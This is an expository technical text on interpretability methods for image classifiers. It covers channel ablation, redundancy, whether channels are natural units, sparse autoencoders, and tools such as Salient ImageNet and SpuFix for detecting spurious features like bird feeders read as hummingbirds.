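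### Two channels that back each other up

Suppose channels A and B both have the value 3 when a picture contains a wheel and 0 when it doesn't. The network computes A + B − 2 and answers "car" if the result is positive. A picture with a wheel scores 4. Switching off either channel lowers that score to 1, which leaves every answer unchanged. Switching off both lowers it to −2, and the network never answers "car". Testing one channel at a time would therefore suggest that the network uses neither, although its answer depends entirely on both.

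If the network computes A + B − 5 instead, a picture with a wheel scores 1. Removing either channel now makes the network miss every car, and removing both lowers accuracy no further. The losses from removing each channel separately therefore add up to twice the loss from removing both. Only the threshold has changed, and the two channels carry the same information as before.

Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026), in *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, measured this kind of redundancy in ResNet-18, VGG-16 and MobileNetV2, all trained on CIFAR-100. They removed 2,720 channels one at a time and replaced each with an estimate calculated from eight others in the same layer. Among removals that noticeably increased the network's error, the estimate helped in 84.3% of cases and undid a median of 68.7% of the damage. Much of the missing information was therefore still in the layer, but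 the next layer's weights had been trained to get it from the removed channel. So ablation can also make a feature look more dependent on one channel than it is.

In *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026), a classifier still gave the right class a probability of 0.61 after losing 70% of the channels in a layer. The channels were ranked by how strongly they focused on one cat's tail, and the highest-ranked were removed first. The probability was 0.83 when channels were removed at random and 0.88 when the lowest-ranked were removed first. The higher-ranked channels were clearly more influential, but the remaining 30% still supported the right class in all three cases.

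### Zero may be an abnormal value

If a channel averages 10, always stays between 9 and 11, and has a readout weight of 2, its variation moves the score by at most 2 points from the average. Setting the channel to zero moves the score by about 20, and nearly all of that shift occurs because zero is far outside the channel's usual range. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) call the loss of information "deletion" and the effect of a misleading replacement "spoofing", and zero ablation measures the two together.

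One way to reduce spoofing is to replace the component with whichever constant does the least harm. No constant contains information about the input, so if zero does more damage than the best constant, the extra damage must come from the value zero itself. In one test, the language model GPT-2-small had to complete sentences with the right name. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% of the damage that zero did, and 33.0% of the damage done by the component's average value.

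These figures may not carry over to image classifiers. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, Morcos and colleagues found that replacing a channel's values with zero did less damage than replacing them with their average. A likely reason is that the ReLU makes zero a common value. If a channel is at 0 for nine images out of ten and at 10 for the tenth, its average of 1 never occurs. Setting the channel to zero changes nothing for the nine images, although it still gives the network a wrong value for the tenth. Zero is riskier for channels that are almost always active, and the mirror-image ranking may favour those because it places channels with large values higher.

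A replacement can also make a set of components look more capable than it is. *FlyHack* (2026) tested a model of the fly's visual system by keeping a few of its 604 connections and replacing the rest. When the replacement was each connection's average response to the same stimulus, a search usually found four or five connections that reproduced most of the behaviour. It found such sets in 16 cases, but only 3 of those cases had any path from the light receptors to the output. The averages themselves had passed on information about the stimulus. When the replacement was zero, no such search succeeded with up to 60 connections.

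### Removing channels together

Because channels interact, ranking them by the effect of removing each one alone may not reveal which set a network needs. In the fly model, the median case needed the 320 connections, out of 604, whose individual removal did the most damage before those connections could reproduce most of the behaviour by themselves.

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) found the same problem in models that combine images and text. It removed attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information between parts of the input. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing a group of 21 heads changed the answer on many examples, and on 85.5% of those, removing one head at a time never changed it. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. How much single removals underestimate a group's effect therefore depends on the model, and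 measuring it requires removing the whole group.

*Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (2025) proposes testing a network with many random combinations of units left on and the rest switched off, giving more weight to the combinations that perform well. Units that are on in those combinations more often than chance are probably important. In the first wheel example, three of the four combinations work (both channels on, only A, or only B). A is on in two of those three, so the method would give it some importance, whereas removing one channel at a time gives it none. A layer of 2,048 channels has far too many combinations to test them all, and the more backups a feature has, the less each of its channels will stand out in a random sample.

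## Are single channels the natural unit of analysis?

The ablation experiments switched off whole channels, and the counts of channels per feature also used the channel as the unit. But other units can represent a layer's output without losing information. For example, if two channels have the values 3 and 1, we can recover both from their sum and difference, 4 and 2, since (4 + 2)/2 = 3 and (4 − 2)/2 = 1. Any rotation of the layer's axes also preserves the information. It replaces each channel with a weighted combination of channels and keeps all distances between images the same. If "wheel" equals the sum of two channels, reading it takes two channels but only one of the new units. So $k$, the number of channels a feature needs, depends on the choice of axes as well as on the network.

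A network's channel axes are special because a ReLU acts on each channel separately. It turns the values (3, −1) into (3, 0). Rotating the axes by 45 degrees first gives about (2.8, 1.4), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (3, −1). *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls such special axes a privileged basis. A privileged basis encourages features to line up with single units but does not guarantee that they will.

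### Random directions and single channels

An early and influential result suggested that single channels are no more meaningful than random combinations of them. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the images $x$ that maximise $\langle \phi(x), e_i \rangle$, where $\phi(x)$ lists the layer's activations and $e_i$ picks out unit $i$. They then replaced $e_i$ with a random direction $v$, which mixes all the units. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the top images for a single unit shared some property, such as a round stroke at the bottom, and so did the top images for a random direction. The results looked similar for AlexNet on ImageNet photographs, and they concluded that meaning lies in the whole space of activations rather than in the individual units.

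The evidence consists of rows of about ten images, judged by eye. Similar images tend to have similar activations, so the image furthest along a direction will probably be followed closely by others that resemble it. The top images would then look related for almost any direction, including one that responds to a mix of unrelated things at slightly lower values. The monarch unit of Gale and colleagues had the same weakness.

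Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the judgement by eye with a count. They used the labelled images and the activation threshold that *Net2Vec* later adopted. They enlarged each channel's map to the size of the image and compared the area where the channel is on, $M_k$, with the labelled area of every concept, $L_c$:

$$IoU_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}.$$

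A channel counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if this score exceeds 0.04. A layer's score is its number of unique detectors, meaning the number of different concepts with at least one detector.

A threshold of 0.04 is lenient. If a channel is on for 1,000 pixels, wheels cover 3,000 and the two areas overlap on 200, the score is 200/3,800, or 0.053. The channel passes as a wheel detector although 80% of its active area shows something else. A much higher threshold would exclude large concepts, because a channel that is on at 0.5% of positions can score at most 0.05 on a concept that fills 10% of them. Human raters partly supported the labels. For the conv-5 channels that people could interpret in an AlexNet, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by other people. For the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, partly because the dataset has few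 names for the simple patterns there.

In the rotation test, Bau and colleagues multiplied the 256 conv-5 channels of an AlexNet trained to recognise places by a random rotation matrix $Q$. If $g$ is the rest of the network, computing $g(Q^\top r)$ from the rotated values $r$ gives exactly the original outputs, so accuracy doesn't change. But the number of unique detectors fell by 80%, with smaller drops for smaller rotations. If most directions corresponded to concepts, as Szegedy and colleagues had proposed, the rotation would have replaced the old detectors with about as many new ones.

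This shows that channels match concepts better than random directions do, but not that channels are the best units available. After a random rotation of 256 axes, each new axis mixes all 256 channels, with typical weights of about 1/16, so the test compares single channels with thoroughly mixed directions. A combination of three or four well-chosen channels could still match a concept better than any one of them, and in *Net2Vec* learned combinations usually did. An extended version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), likewise concludes that units are more interpretable than one would expect of an arbitrary basis.

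The strength of the alignment also varies with training. AlexNets with different random starts had similar numbers of detectors. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales each channel to a standard mean and spread, reduced the number considerably, while accuracy rose slightly from 50.0% to 50.5%. Bau and colleagues suggest that the rescaling makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes during training. This is doubtful, since batch normalisation works on each channel separately and the ReLU still favours the channel axes. In their comparison of architectures, ResNet had the most unique detectors, although ResNets use batch normalisation throughout.

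Width probably accounts for some of ResNet's lead, because layers with more channels tend to have more unique detectors. Widening AlexNet's conv-5 from 256 to 768 channels produced many more detectors at almost the same accuracy, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 added few new concepts.

### Do the same channels come back?

Matching a human concept is one reason to call a channel a natural unit. Researchers can also test this without labels by training the same architecture from a different random start and checking whether the same channels reappear, in any order. If the channel axes were arbitrary, each run should learn a different rotation of the features.

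Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four versions of AlexNet on ImageNet, with accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%. They recorded every channel's activations over the validation images and correlated each channel of one network with each channel of another. They then paired the channels one to one to maximize the sum of the correlations. They also tried a looser matching, in which several channels may share a partner. In another test, they replaced correlation with mutual information, which also picks up non-linear relations. This change of measure made little difference, and seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

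Where the one-to-one pairing failed, they predicted each channel $y_j$ of the second network from a weighted sum of the channels $x_i$ of the first, choosing the weights to minimise

$$\sum_j \Big(y_j - \sum_i w_{ji}\,x_i\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j,i} |w_{ji}|,$$

with the squared errors summed over images and positions. The second term charges for every non-zero weight, so a larger $\lambda$ forces the prediction to use fewer channels.

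| Layer | Channels | No partner with correlation above 0.5 | Prediction error, $\lambda = 0$ | Prediction error, $\lambda = 10^{-3}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv-1 | 96 | 17% | 0.170 | 0.172 |
| conv-2 | 256 | 37% | 0.372 | 0.392 |
| conv-3 | 384 | 63% | 0.434 | 0.462 |
| conv-4 | 384 | 92% | 0.478 | 0.477 |
| conv-5 | 256 | 75% | 0.484 | 0.436 |

Li and colleagues read a close one-to-one match between channels as a sign of a local code. The two networks started from different random weights and still each learned a channel for the same feature, so something about that axis must have made it worth learning. If a channel has no single match but a few channels of the other network predict it well, the two networks represent the same small group of features along different axes. Li and colleagues call this a slightly distributed code. They would have called the code fully distributed if every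 prediction had needed most of the layer.

The threshold of 0.5 fits this reading quite well. If a channel is the sum of $m$ unrelated channels of equal variance, its correlation with each of them is $1/\sqrt{m}$, which is 0.71 for two channels and exactly 0.5 for four. A channel with no match above 0.5 is therefore a mixture of at least four such channels, or responds to something that the other network does not represent linearly. But a correlation just above 0.5 means that two channels share only a quarter of their variation, so some of the "matched" channels are only weakly related.

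In the first layer, a slightly stronger penalty left an average of 4.7 channels per prediction, with an error of 0.235. In the second, predictions used an average of only 2.5 channels, with the error of 0.392 shown in the table. Li and colleagues conclude that these two layers mix local and slightly distributed codes. But the second-layer predictions are inaccurate. Under the strongest penalty they tried, the errors were between 0.48 and 0.52 in all five layers, which is presumably the error of a model that predicts almost nothing. Compared with that baseline, the first-layer predictions remove about half of the error and the second-layer ones less than a quarter. Predictions from all 256 conv-2 channels are only slightly better.

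From conv-3 onwards the predictions were so poor that Li and colleagues drew no conclusion. They suspected either that the networks had learned different features or that the mapping had trained badly. Bad training explains at least part of the failure, because in conv-5 the penalised model does better than the unpenalised one, which could have learned the same weights. The evidence is therefore inconclusive in the layers that matter most for object features. The counts for cats, cars and sofas in AlexNet came from conv-5, where three quarters of the channels have no close partner in a retrained copy.

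Even when the networks represent the same features, they may use different numbers of channels to do so. If one network uses six channels for faces and another uses five, the one-to-one pairing must match the sixth channel with an almost unrelated one, although both networks represent faces equally well.

Later work examines how the real axes compare with rotated ones. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) extends the pairing to layers of different widths by allowing one channel to have several partial partners. Like the method of Li and colleagues, its measure is unaffected by the order of the channels but changes under rotation, whereas most measures of similarity between networks are unaffected by either. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) studied the question in brains as well as networks in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*. According to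 *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026), a later paper by Khosla and others found that the axes of vision networks, hearing networks and sensory areas of the brain match across systems more closely than randomly rotated axes do.

In language models, the same 2026 paper found that the models' own axes carry information that a rotation would lose, but that the best possible rotation aligns two models better than those axes do. Older evidence on AlexNet similarly shows that a channel is usually a better unit than a random direction but a worse one than a well-chosen combination of channels.

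It is less clear why this is so. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues that a hard task forces different systems towards the same axes. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* starts from the hypothesis that non-linear functions such as the ReLU make some axes more useful than others. It also points out that networks contain units selective for particular classes, although there is no biological reason for them to single out faces or food.

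### Splitting a channel in two

If channels are good but imperfect units, researchers can try to repair them one at a time. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, split a channel that responds to two unrelated things into two channels that each respond to one. In their example, channel 1660 in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 responds to both digital clocks and cauliflowers.

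Their algorithm first looks for channels that matter to at least two classes. A channel matters to a class if it supplies more than 3% of the class score in at least 75% of the class's training images. Such a channel may simply detect a feature that two classes share, such as the fur of two dog breeds. To check, the algorithm computes, for each class, how much each channel in the previous layer contributes to the channel on average. Two dog breeds should activate a fur detector through much the same earlier channels, while clocks and cauliflowers should activate a shared channel through different ones. If the two lists of contributions have a cosine similarity below 0.5, the algorithm treats the channel as polysemantic. The similarity for clocks and cauliflowers was 0.47.

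It then sorts the channel's incoming connections into those that matter mainly for clocks, those that matter mainly for cauliflowers, and the rest. Let $A$, $B$ and $N$ be what these groups contribute for a given image, so that the original channel has the value $A + B + N$ before any ReLU. The first new channel keeps $A + N$ and the second keeps $B + N$. The sum of the two would count $N$ twice, so a third channel carries $N$ alone and enters with a weight of −1:

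$$(A + N) + (B + N) - N = A + B + N.$$

For a clock picture with $A = 4$, $B = 1$ and $N = 0.5$, the new channels have the values 4.5, 1.5 and 0.5. The total is still 5.5, and the network's predictions don't change.

Hesse and colleagues evaluated the split on ImageNet validation images for every channel that met their criteria. The table gives the average activation of each new channel as a percentage of the original channel's.

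| Images | First new channel | Second new channel | Third channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| First class | 114% | −9% | 0% |
| Second class | −21% | 125% | 0% |

The separation is clear. By the formula, the sum of the first two percentages minus the third should be 100, but the results are 105 and 104, so the averages probably don't cover exactly the quantities that the construction adds up. The evaluation includes only the two classes for which the algorithm split each channel, and only images in which the channel contributed noticeably, so it doesn't show whether a new channel also responds to a third class. Any response that comes through $N$ would appear in both new channels.

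The 3% criterion limits the method to sparsely encoded features. With 2,048 channels in the layer, 3% of the class score is about sixty times an equal share, so a feature spread evenly over a hundred channels could not qualify. The algorithm also needs class labels and handles only two classes at a time. Hesse and colleagues chose its main thresholds by hand.

A successor method, *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026), needs no labels. It collects the image regions that activate a unit most strongly, lists what each unit in the previous layer contributed to each of these activations, and clusters the lists. Each cluster becomes a new subunit. If an incoming weight matters clearly more to one group of subunits, it goes entirely to that group. Otherwise, all the subunits share it equally. As in the earlier method, the parts add up to the original unit, but without a correcting channel.

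Splitting channels leaves fewer features in each one, but it doesn't concentrate a feature that is spread across many channels. If a hundred polysemantic channels each encode a little of "sofa", splitting them produces at least a hundred cleaner subunits that each still encode a little of it. Bağcı and colleagues acknowledge that subunits from different neurons may encode the same concept. They could prune the duplicates, but then the network would no longer compute exactly the same function.

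### One concept vector per image

Concept vectors deal with distributed features by giving each channel a weight, as *Net2Vec* does. They normally assume that one set of weights fits all images of the concept. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, drop this assumption and fit a separate vector for every image. For an image $x$ with a labelled mask $c$, they look for

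$$v^* = \arg\min_v\; \mathcal{L}\big(P(v; x),\, c\big),$$

where $P(v; x)$ is the mask obtained by weighting the channel maps with $v$ and enlarging the result, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far it is from the labelled one. They call $v^*$ a local concept embedding, or LoCE. A thousand pictures of cars give a thousand vectors, and clusters among them may correspond to kinds of car that the network treats differently.

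Suppose nearby cars activate only channel 1 and distant cars only channel 2. The local vectors will be close to (1, 0) or (0, 1), while a global vector must use both channels. "Car" then looks distributed over two channels, although one channel is enough in any single image. Some of the large counts for whole classes could arise the same way, as in the dog breed example. Global vectors also tend to lose the smaller groups. Mikriukov and colleagues report that training on as few as 50 to 100 images averages these groups out.

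The method was tested on three datasets and six architectures, including transformers. Its masks were about as good as those of global methods. In one layer of the object detector DETR, the vectors for cars, buses and trucks overlapped. Methods that use a single vector per concept or strictly separate regions could not have revealed this overlap.

The main drawback of local vectors is that they depend on the individual image. A local vector separates the car from the rest of the picture, so a red car on grass and the same car on a red carpet can yield quite different weights. Mikriukov and colleagues present this as an advantage because it exposes background bias, but it also means that a cluster of vectors may reflect a kind of background rather than a kind of car. They accept that the vectors describe the concept somewhat less well across all images.

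The weights may also be poorly determined. With 2,048 channels and a map of 20 × 20 positions, a linear model has 2,048 weights to fit but only 400 positions, so many different weight vectors will usually reproduce the mask equally well. Mikriukov and colleagues argue that a linear model is too simple to overfit the few positions in one image, but this is not convincing for wide layers. The fitting procedure determines which vector is found, so it would be risky to read a single large weight as evidence about that channel.

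### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for new units without any labels. It is a small network that turns a layer's activations $x$ into a code $f(x)$ in which most entries are zero, and then reconstructs the activations from the code as $g(f(x))$. Sahoo and Junkin (2025), in *The Deepfake Detective*, use the standard loss

$$L = \big\|x - g(f(x))\big\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\big\|f(x)\big\|_1.$$

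The first term of the autoencoder's loss penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second adds up the absolute values in the code, which favours representing each image with few active units. Each unit corresponds to a direction in the original layer, and the code can have more entries than the layer has channels, so features that share channels can have separate units.

The second term also shrinks the code values and removes small ones. Suppose a unit's direction has length one and is at right angles to the others, and the activations extend a distance $a$ along it. The code value $h$ then minimises $(a - h)^2 + \lambda h$, which gives $h = a - \lambda/2$, or zero if $a$ is below $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, a strong feature of size 3 shrinks to 2.5 and a weak one of size 0.4 becomes zero. A larger penalty therefore gives a sparser code but loses more weak features, which may be the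 ones that cause a rare failure. Several newer autoencoders avoid the shrinkage, for example by keeping only the largest few entries (TopK) or by setting entries below a learned threshold to zero (JumpReLU).

Bağcı and colleagues compared their splitting method with several of these autoencoders on DINOv2, a transformer image model. They replaced its last-layer activations with each method's reconstruction and measured the resulting classifier's accuracy. "Variation reproduced" is the share of the variation in the original activations that the reconstruction captures. The coherence score measures how closely the inputs that activate a unit most resemble one another.

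| Units | Coherence | Variation reproduced | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 100% | 84.3% |
| Basic SAE | 19.3 | 47.8% | 77.6% |
| TopK SAE | 47.6 | 88.6% | 82.2% |
| JumpReLU SAE | 22.6 | 99.97% | 84.3% |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 56.9 | 90.3% | 82.9% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 100% | 84.3% |

The autoencoders whose units are more coherent than the original neurons lose about a tenth of the variation and one or two points of accuracy. JumpReLU loses almost nothing, but its units are less coherent than the original neurons. A two-point loss in overall accuracy may be harmless for many purposes, but someone investigating a model's rare errors would need to know which images it affects.

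Coherence depends only on a unit's strongest activations, which are also what Szegedy and colleagues examined. Bağcı and colleagues therefore also tested how well a single concept predicts a unit's activation over the whole image set. DUNE scored 34.1 and the best autoencoder 33.0, against 10.5 for the original neurons, so both methods improve greatly on the neurons and DUNE's lead over the autoencoder nearly disappears. DUNE's units are also active on most inputs and can be negative, which makes them harder to interpret than a sparse code. These figures come from a transformer, and the trade-off between clean units and accurate reconstruction could differ in a convolutional network.

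An autoencoder's units also depend on the training run and on the images. When only the random start changed, the units of an autoencoder designed for stability had an average similarity of 86.9% from run to run, and the other autoencoders scored lower. (DUNE scored 91.7%.) Sahoo and Junkin trained theirs on parts of a vision-language model that they had adapted to detect faked photographs, using 250 real and 250 fake faces. They found that only a small share of the code entries was ever active and took this as a sign of redundancy in the model. It could equally be a sign of how little 500 pictures of faces vary, because training does not favor keeping units for things missing from the images, such as snow.

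### Whether the network uses the new units

As with single channels, a readout can find a feature along a direction that the network doesn't use. Suppose the next layer uses only the difference between channels 1 and 2. Adding the same amount to both channels then has no effect on the output. But if both channels increase with the image's brightness, a readout can still find brightness in their sum, so the vector (1, 1) will seem to be a very good brightness unit even though the network doesn't use it. This objection applies to concept vectors, which are readouts, and to sparse autoencoders, whose loss rewards accurate reconstruction of the activations but doesn't take the network's output into account. Hesse and colleagues cite work in which autoencoders produced interpretable units even from untrained transformers with random weights.

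The units made by splitting a channel are better candidates for the natural unit, because they add up to a value that the network passes on. But the next layer receives only this sum, and may give it a small weight.

Finding out requires an intervention, and Bağcı and colleagues performed one on an image-captioning model. For example, they asked the model whether a picture contained a cake, found the subunits that contributed most to a "yes", and suppressed them. The captions then left out the cake but kept more of the other objects than after suppressing autoencoder units or the original neurons.

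This is good evidence that the subunits affect the output, but weaker evidence about what they do in normal operation, because suppression here meant setting each subunit to a negative multiple of its maximum. That is even more abnormal than setting it to zero, which may account for part of the effect.

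## Tools that find model failures by reading features

An image classifier can learn to recognise a class partly by something that tends to appear with it. Hummingbirds often hover at bird feeders, so a classifier may treat a feeder as evidence for a hummingbird and label an image of a feeder alone "hummingbird". Researchers call the feeder a spurious feature, and the bird's beak or wings core features. Test accuracy rarely exposes the problem, because feeders mostly appear with hummingbirds in the test images too. Several tools look for spurious features in the network itself. They differ in whether they rely on a single channel to encode a feature such as the feeder.

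### The five most important channels

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient Imagenet*, look for spurious features one channel at a time, in the 2,048 pooled channels that feed the classifier of a ResNet-50. They give channel $j$ an importance for class $i$,

$$IV_{i,j} = \bar r_j(i)\, w_{i,j},$$

where $\bar r_j(i)$ is the channel's average value over the training images that the network assigns to the class, and $w_{i,j}$ is its readout weight. If the car photograph from the four-channel example were typical of its class, the importances for "car" would be (6, −1, 0, 1). Apart from a constant, they add up to the average class score, so the ranking shows how much of that score each channel supplies. Singla and Feizi keep the top five channels for each class.

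Five paid workers then judge what each channel responds to. They see the five images of the class that activate it most, heatmaps of where it is active, and copies of the images altered to raise its value. Each worker decides whether the highlighted thing is part of the main object, a separate object or background, and the majority vote determines whether the channel counts as core or spurious. This gave 1,160 judgements across 232 ImageNet classes, and 160 of them, in 93 classes, were "spurious". All five channels were spurious for the classes "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt".

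Singla and Feizi then used the labels to test other models. For each channel, they took the 65 images of the class that activate it most and used the channel's heatmap as a mask $\mathbf{m}$. They replaced each image $\mathbf{x}$ with $\mathbf{x} + \sigma(\mathbf{z} \odot \mathbf{m})$, where $\mathbf{z}$ is random noise, so the noise falls mainly on the region the channel responds to. An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised 95.4% of drakes (male ducks). Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5%, while noise on any of the core regions, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6%.

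Drakes are a striking case. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious region did at least 20% more damage than noise on some core region. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a single unimportant core region is enough for a class to qualify. Averaged over classes, four ordinary networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core ones.

The noise test works on images, so the model under test needs no channel for water. The earlier step, selecting channels by rank and inspecting them individually, does assume that a feature sits in one channel. Singla and Feizi recommend inspecting more channels, and their results suggest that five are too few. Every rank from first to fifth contained at least 19 spurious channels, and the fourth and fifth ranks contained more than the earlier ones.

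### How well people can read a channel

The channels came from an adversarially trained ResNet-50. In an ordinary network, tiny changes to many pixels can raise a channel's value sharply, so an image altered to activate a channel may look like noise. Adversarial training makes the network less sensitive to such changes, so raising a channel's value takes a visible change, such as more feathers or more water. A person can then see what the channel responds to.

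The adversarially trained networks in this section have features that are easier to read, but they classify about 57% to 61% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 74% to 81% for ordinary ResNet-50s. An engineer who uses an adversarially trained network to find features is therefore studying a different model from the one in use, and has to check that the same features affect both.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, measured how much adversarial training helps. They collected over 130,000 answers from participants about 767 units from nine models. For each answer, a participant saw nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then chose which of two new images activates it more. The examples were photographs in one condition and synthetic images designed to activate the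 unit in the other.

With photographs, people chose correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 was clearly easier to read than the ordinary one when people saw synthetic images, but not when they saw photographs. Photographs were still more helpful than synthetic images. A tool like Singla and Feizi's therefore probably benefits from adversarial training mainly through its altered images, and less through the five top photographs.

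Larger models were no easier to read. The nine models ranged from 6.8 million parameters (GoogLeNet) to 89 million (ConvNeXt-B), and their training sets from one million images to 400 million. The newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, did worse than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. Even the 80% overstates how readable the units are, because the two new images were those that activated the unit most and least in the whole dataset. Zimmermann and colleagues report that performance fell dramatically when the images were less extreme. A label based on a channel's top five images may therefore describe those images correctly but be little help in predicting how the channel responds to an average one.

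### A feeder spread over 100 channels

Suppose that a bird feeder raises the "hummingbird" score by 10 points, with each of 100 channels contributing 0.1, and that feeders appear in 15% of the class's training images. On average, the feeder adds only 0.015 to each channel's importance. A channel for wings that contributes half a point to every image has an importance of 0.5, more than thirty times as much. The feeder therefore won't lift any of the 100 channels into the top five, although together they can decide the prediction.

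Listing more channels would not necessarily help. Suppose each channel's contribution also varies for other reasons, independently of the other channels, in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3. A feeder shifts the contribution by a third of that. On average, about 1.6 of the five images that activate a channel most would show a feeder, compared with 0.75 of five random images from the class. A person looking at those top five images would have little reason to write down "feeder", even if the list included all 100 channels.

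In contrast, the feeder shifts the sum of the 100 channels by 10 points, while the other variation partly cancels and has a standard deviation of only 3. A threshold halfway between the average sums with and without a feeder classifies about 95% of images correctly, and the five images with the highest sums would almost certainly all contain a feeder.

Even a feeder with its own channel could be missed, because the ranking uses averages. Suppose the feeder appears in 15% of the images. If it added 10 points, all through one channel, that channel's importance from the feeder would be 1.5, and it would probably make the list. If it added only 2 points, the importance would be 0.3, less than that of the wing channel. A feature may therefore be missing from the list because it is rare, even if it isn't distributed across channels.

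### Combinations of channels that vary together

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, replace single channels with principal components, which they compute separately for each class. For an image $x$, let $\psi_k(x)$ list what each channel contributes to the score of class $k$, meaning its value times its readout weight, and let $\bar\psi_k$ be the average list for the class. If $v_l$ is the $l$-th component, that component contributes

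$$\alpha_l(x) = \Big(\sum_j v_{l,j}\Big)\sum_j v_{l,j}\,\big(\psi_{k,j}(x) - \bar\psi_{k,j}\big),$$

where $v_{l,j}$ is the component's weight for channel $j$. The contributions of all the components, plus a constant, add up exactly to the class score.

This suits distributed features because a feature that affects many channels makes them rise and fall together. In the earlier example, the feeder adds about 1.4% to the variance of any single channel. Along the direction that weights the 100 channels equally, it adds 142%, so the variance there is more than twice that of any other direction in those channels. Principal component analysis would find this direction if there were enough images to estimate the variances well. Ignoring the other variation, an image with a feeder would get $\alpha = 8.5$ and one without would get −1.5, a difference equal to the full 10 points the feeder adds.

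To find harmful components, Neuhaus and colleagues take the 128 with the largest variance in each class. For each one, they start from a plain grey image and change it, within a fixed limit, to maximize $\alpha_l$. They need an adversarially trained network here too, because otherwise the result would be meaningless noise. They keep the ten components whose images the network assigns to the class with the highest confidence. If an image shows a feeder but no bird, and the network classifies it as a hummingbird with high confidence, the feeder alone is probably enough to produce that prediction.

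In a study by Neuhaus and colleagues, one person inspected ten components for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes in about 13 hours. A second person checked the results, which left 322 spurious components in 233 classes. The researchers then searched nine million photographs for images that show the spurious feature without the object. Ordinary classifiers labelled feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. In two of the photographs, bees sat on a feeder, and the classifiers still predicted "hummingbird", although "bee" is an ImageNet class.

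By Neuhaus and colleagues' count, the method based on the top five channels found more spurious features than theirs when extended to all of ImageNet (630 in 357 classes), but its criteria are looser because a feature doesn't have to trigger the class on its own. The channel method had reported no spurious feature for 46 of the 100 classes in their test set, but that set favours their method because it contains only classes for which their method had found a spurious feature.

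They also computed their top five components on Singla and Feizi's own network, which makes the comparison fairer. For hummingbirds, none of the top five channels revealed the feeder. The channels also repeated one another. For "badger", three of the five had the same five top images. For "groom", four channels showed nearly the same thing, yet the workers had labelled three of them spurious and one core. The components for "groom" were more varied, showing brides, ceiling lights and trees. In each method's worst class, the lists of top images shared 28 identical pairs for channels and 10 for components.

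One would expect repetition if several strong channels encode the same feature. A distributed encoding can harm a top-five inspection because a feature with several strong channels takes up several places on the list, and a feature with many weak channels does not appear on it.

The hummingbird result still doesn't show that the feeder feature was distributed across channels. Neuhaus and colleagues found feeders in 15% of the class's training images, so the feature's average contribution would be small even if one channel carried all of it. The component's weights, $v_{l,j}$, could show whether it was distributed. For a component of length one, $1/\sum_j v_{l,j}^4$ is 1 if a single channel carries it and 100 if a hundred channels share it equally.

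Principal components can also miss features or merge them. A background that appears in every image of a class adds to the average but not to the variation, so no component will represent it, whereas the ranking by importance could. Components must also be at right angles to one another, which real features need not be, so two features that often occur together can end up in one component. The hummingbird component seems to mix feeders with flowers. Its synthetic image shows red flowers as well as a feeder, and many of the photographs retrieved with it contained only flowers.

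### Removing a component

Neuhaus and colleagues also use the components in a repair called SpuFix, which requires no retraining. It subtracts a spurious component's contribution from the class score whenever that contribution is positive. In the feeder example, SpuFix would lower the contribution of 8.5 to 0 and leave the contribution of −1.5 unchanged, so the feeder's advantage would shrink from 10 points to 1.5.

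A component can carry over to a different network, unlike a list of channel numbers. For a second network, SpuFix finds the direction in that network's channels whose value varies most closely with $\alpha_l$ over the training images of the class. It doesn't need to match individual channels, and the second network can be a transformer.

The test set, Spurious ImageNet, contains 75 photographs for each of 100 classes, each showing the class's spurious feature without the object. The score is the area under the curve (AUC), which measures how often the classifier gives the class a higher probability for an image of the object than for one of these photographs. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

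| Network | AUC before | AUC after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.630 | 0.763 | 57.4% | 56.8% |
| ResNet-101 | 0.748 | 0.795 | 82.8% | 82.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.819 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L, pre-trained on a larger ImageNet | 0.910 | 0.913 | 87.0% | 87.0% |

SpuFix works best on the network that supplied the components and much less well on the others. Training on a larger version of ImageNet, in which some of the spurious features have their own classes, helped ConvNeXt-L far more than SpuFix did.

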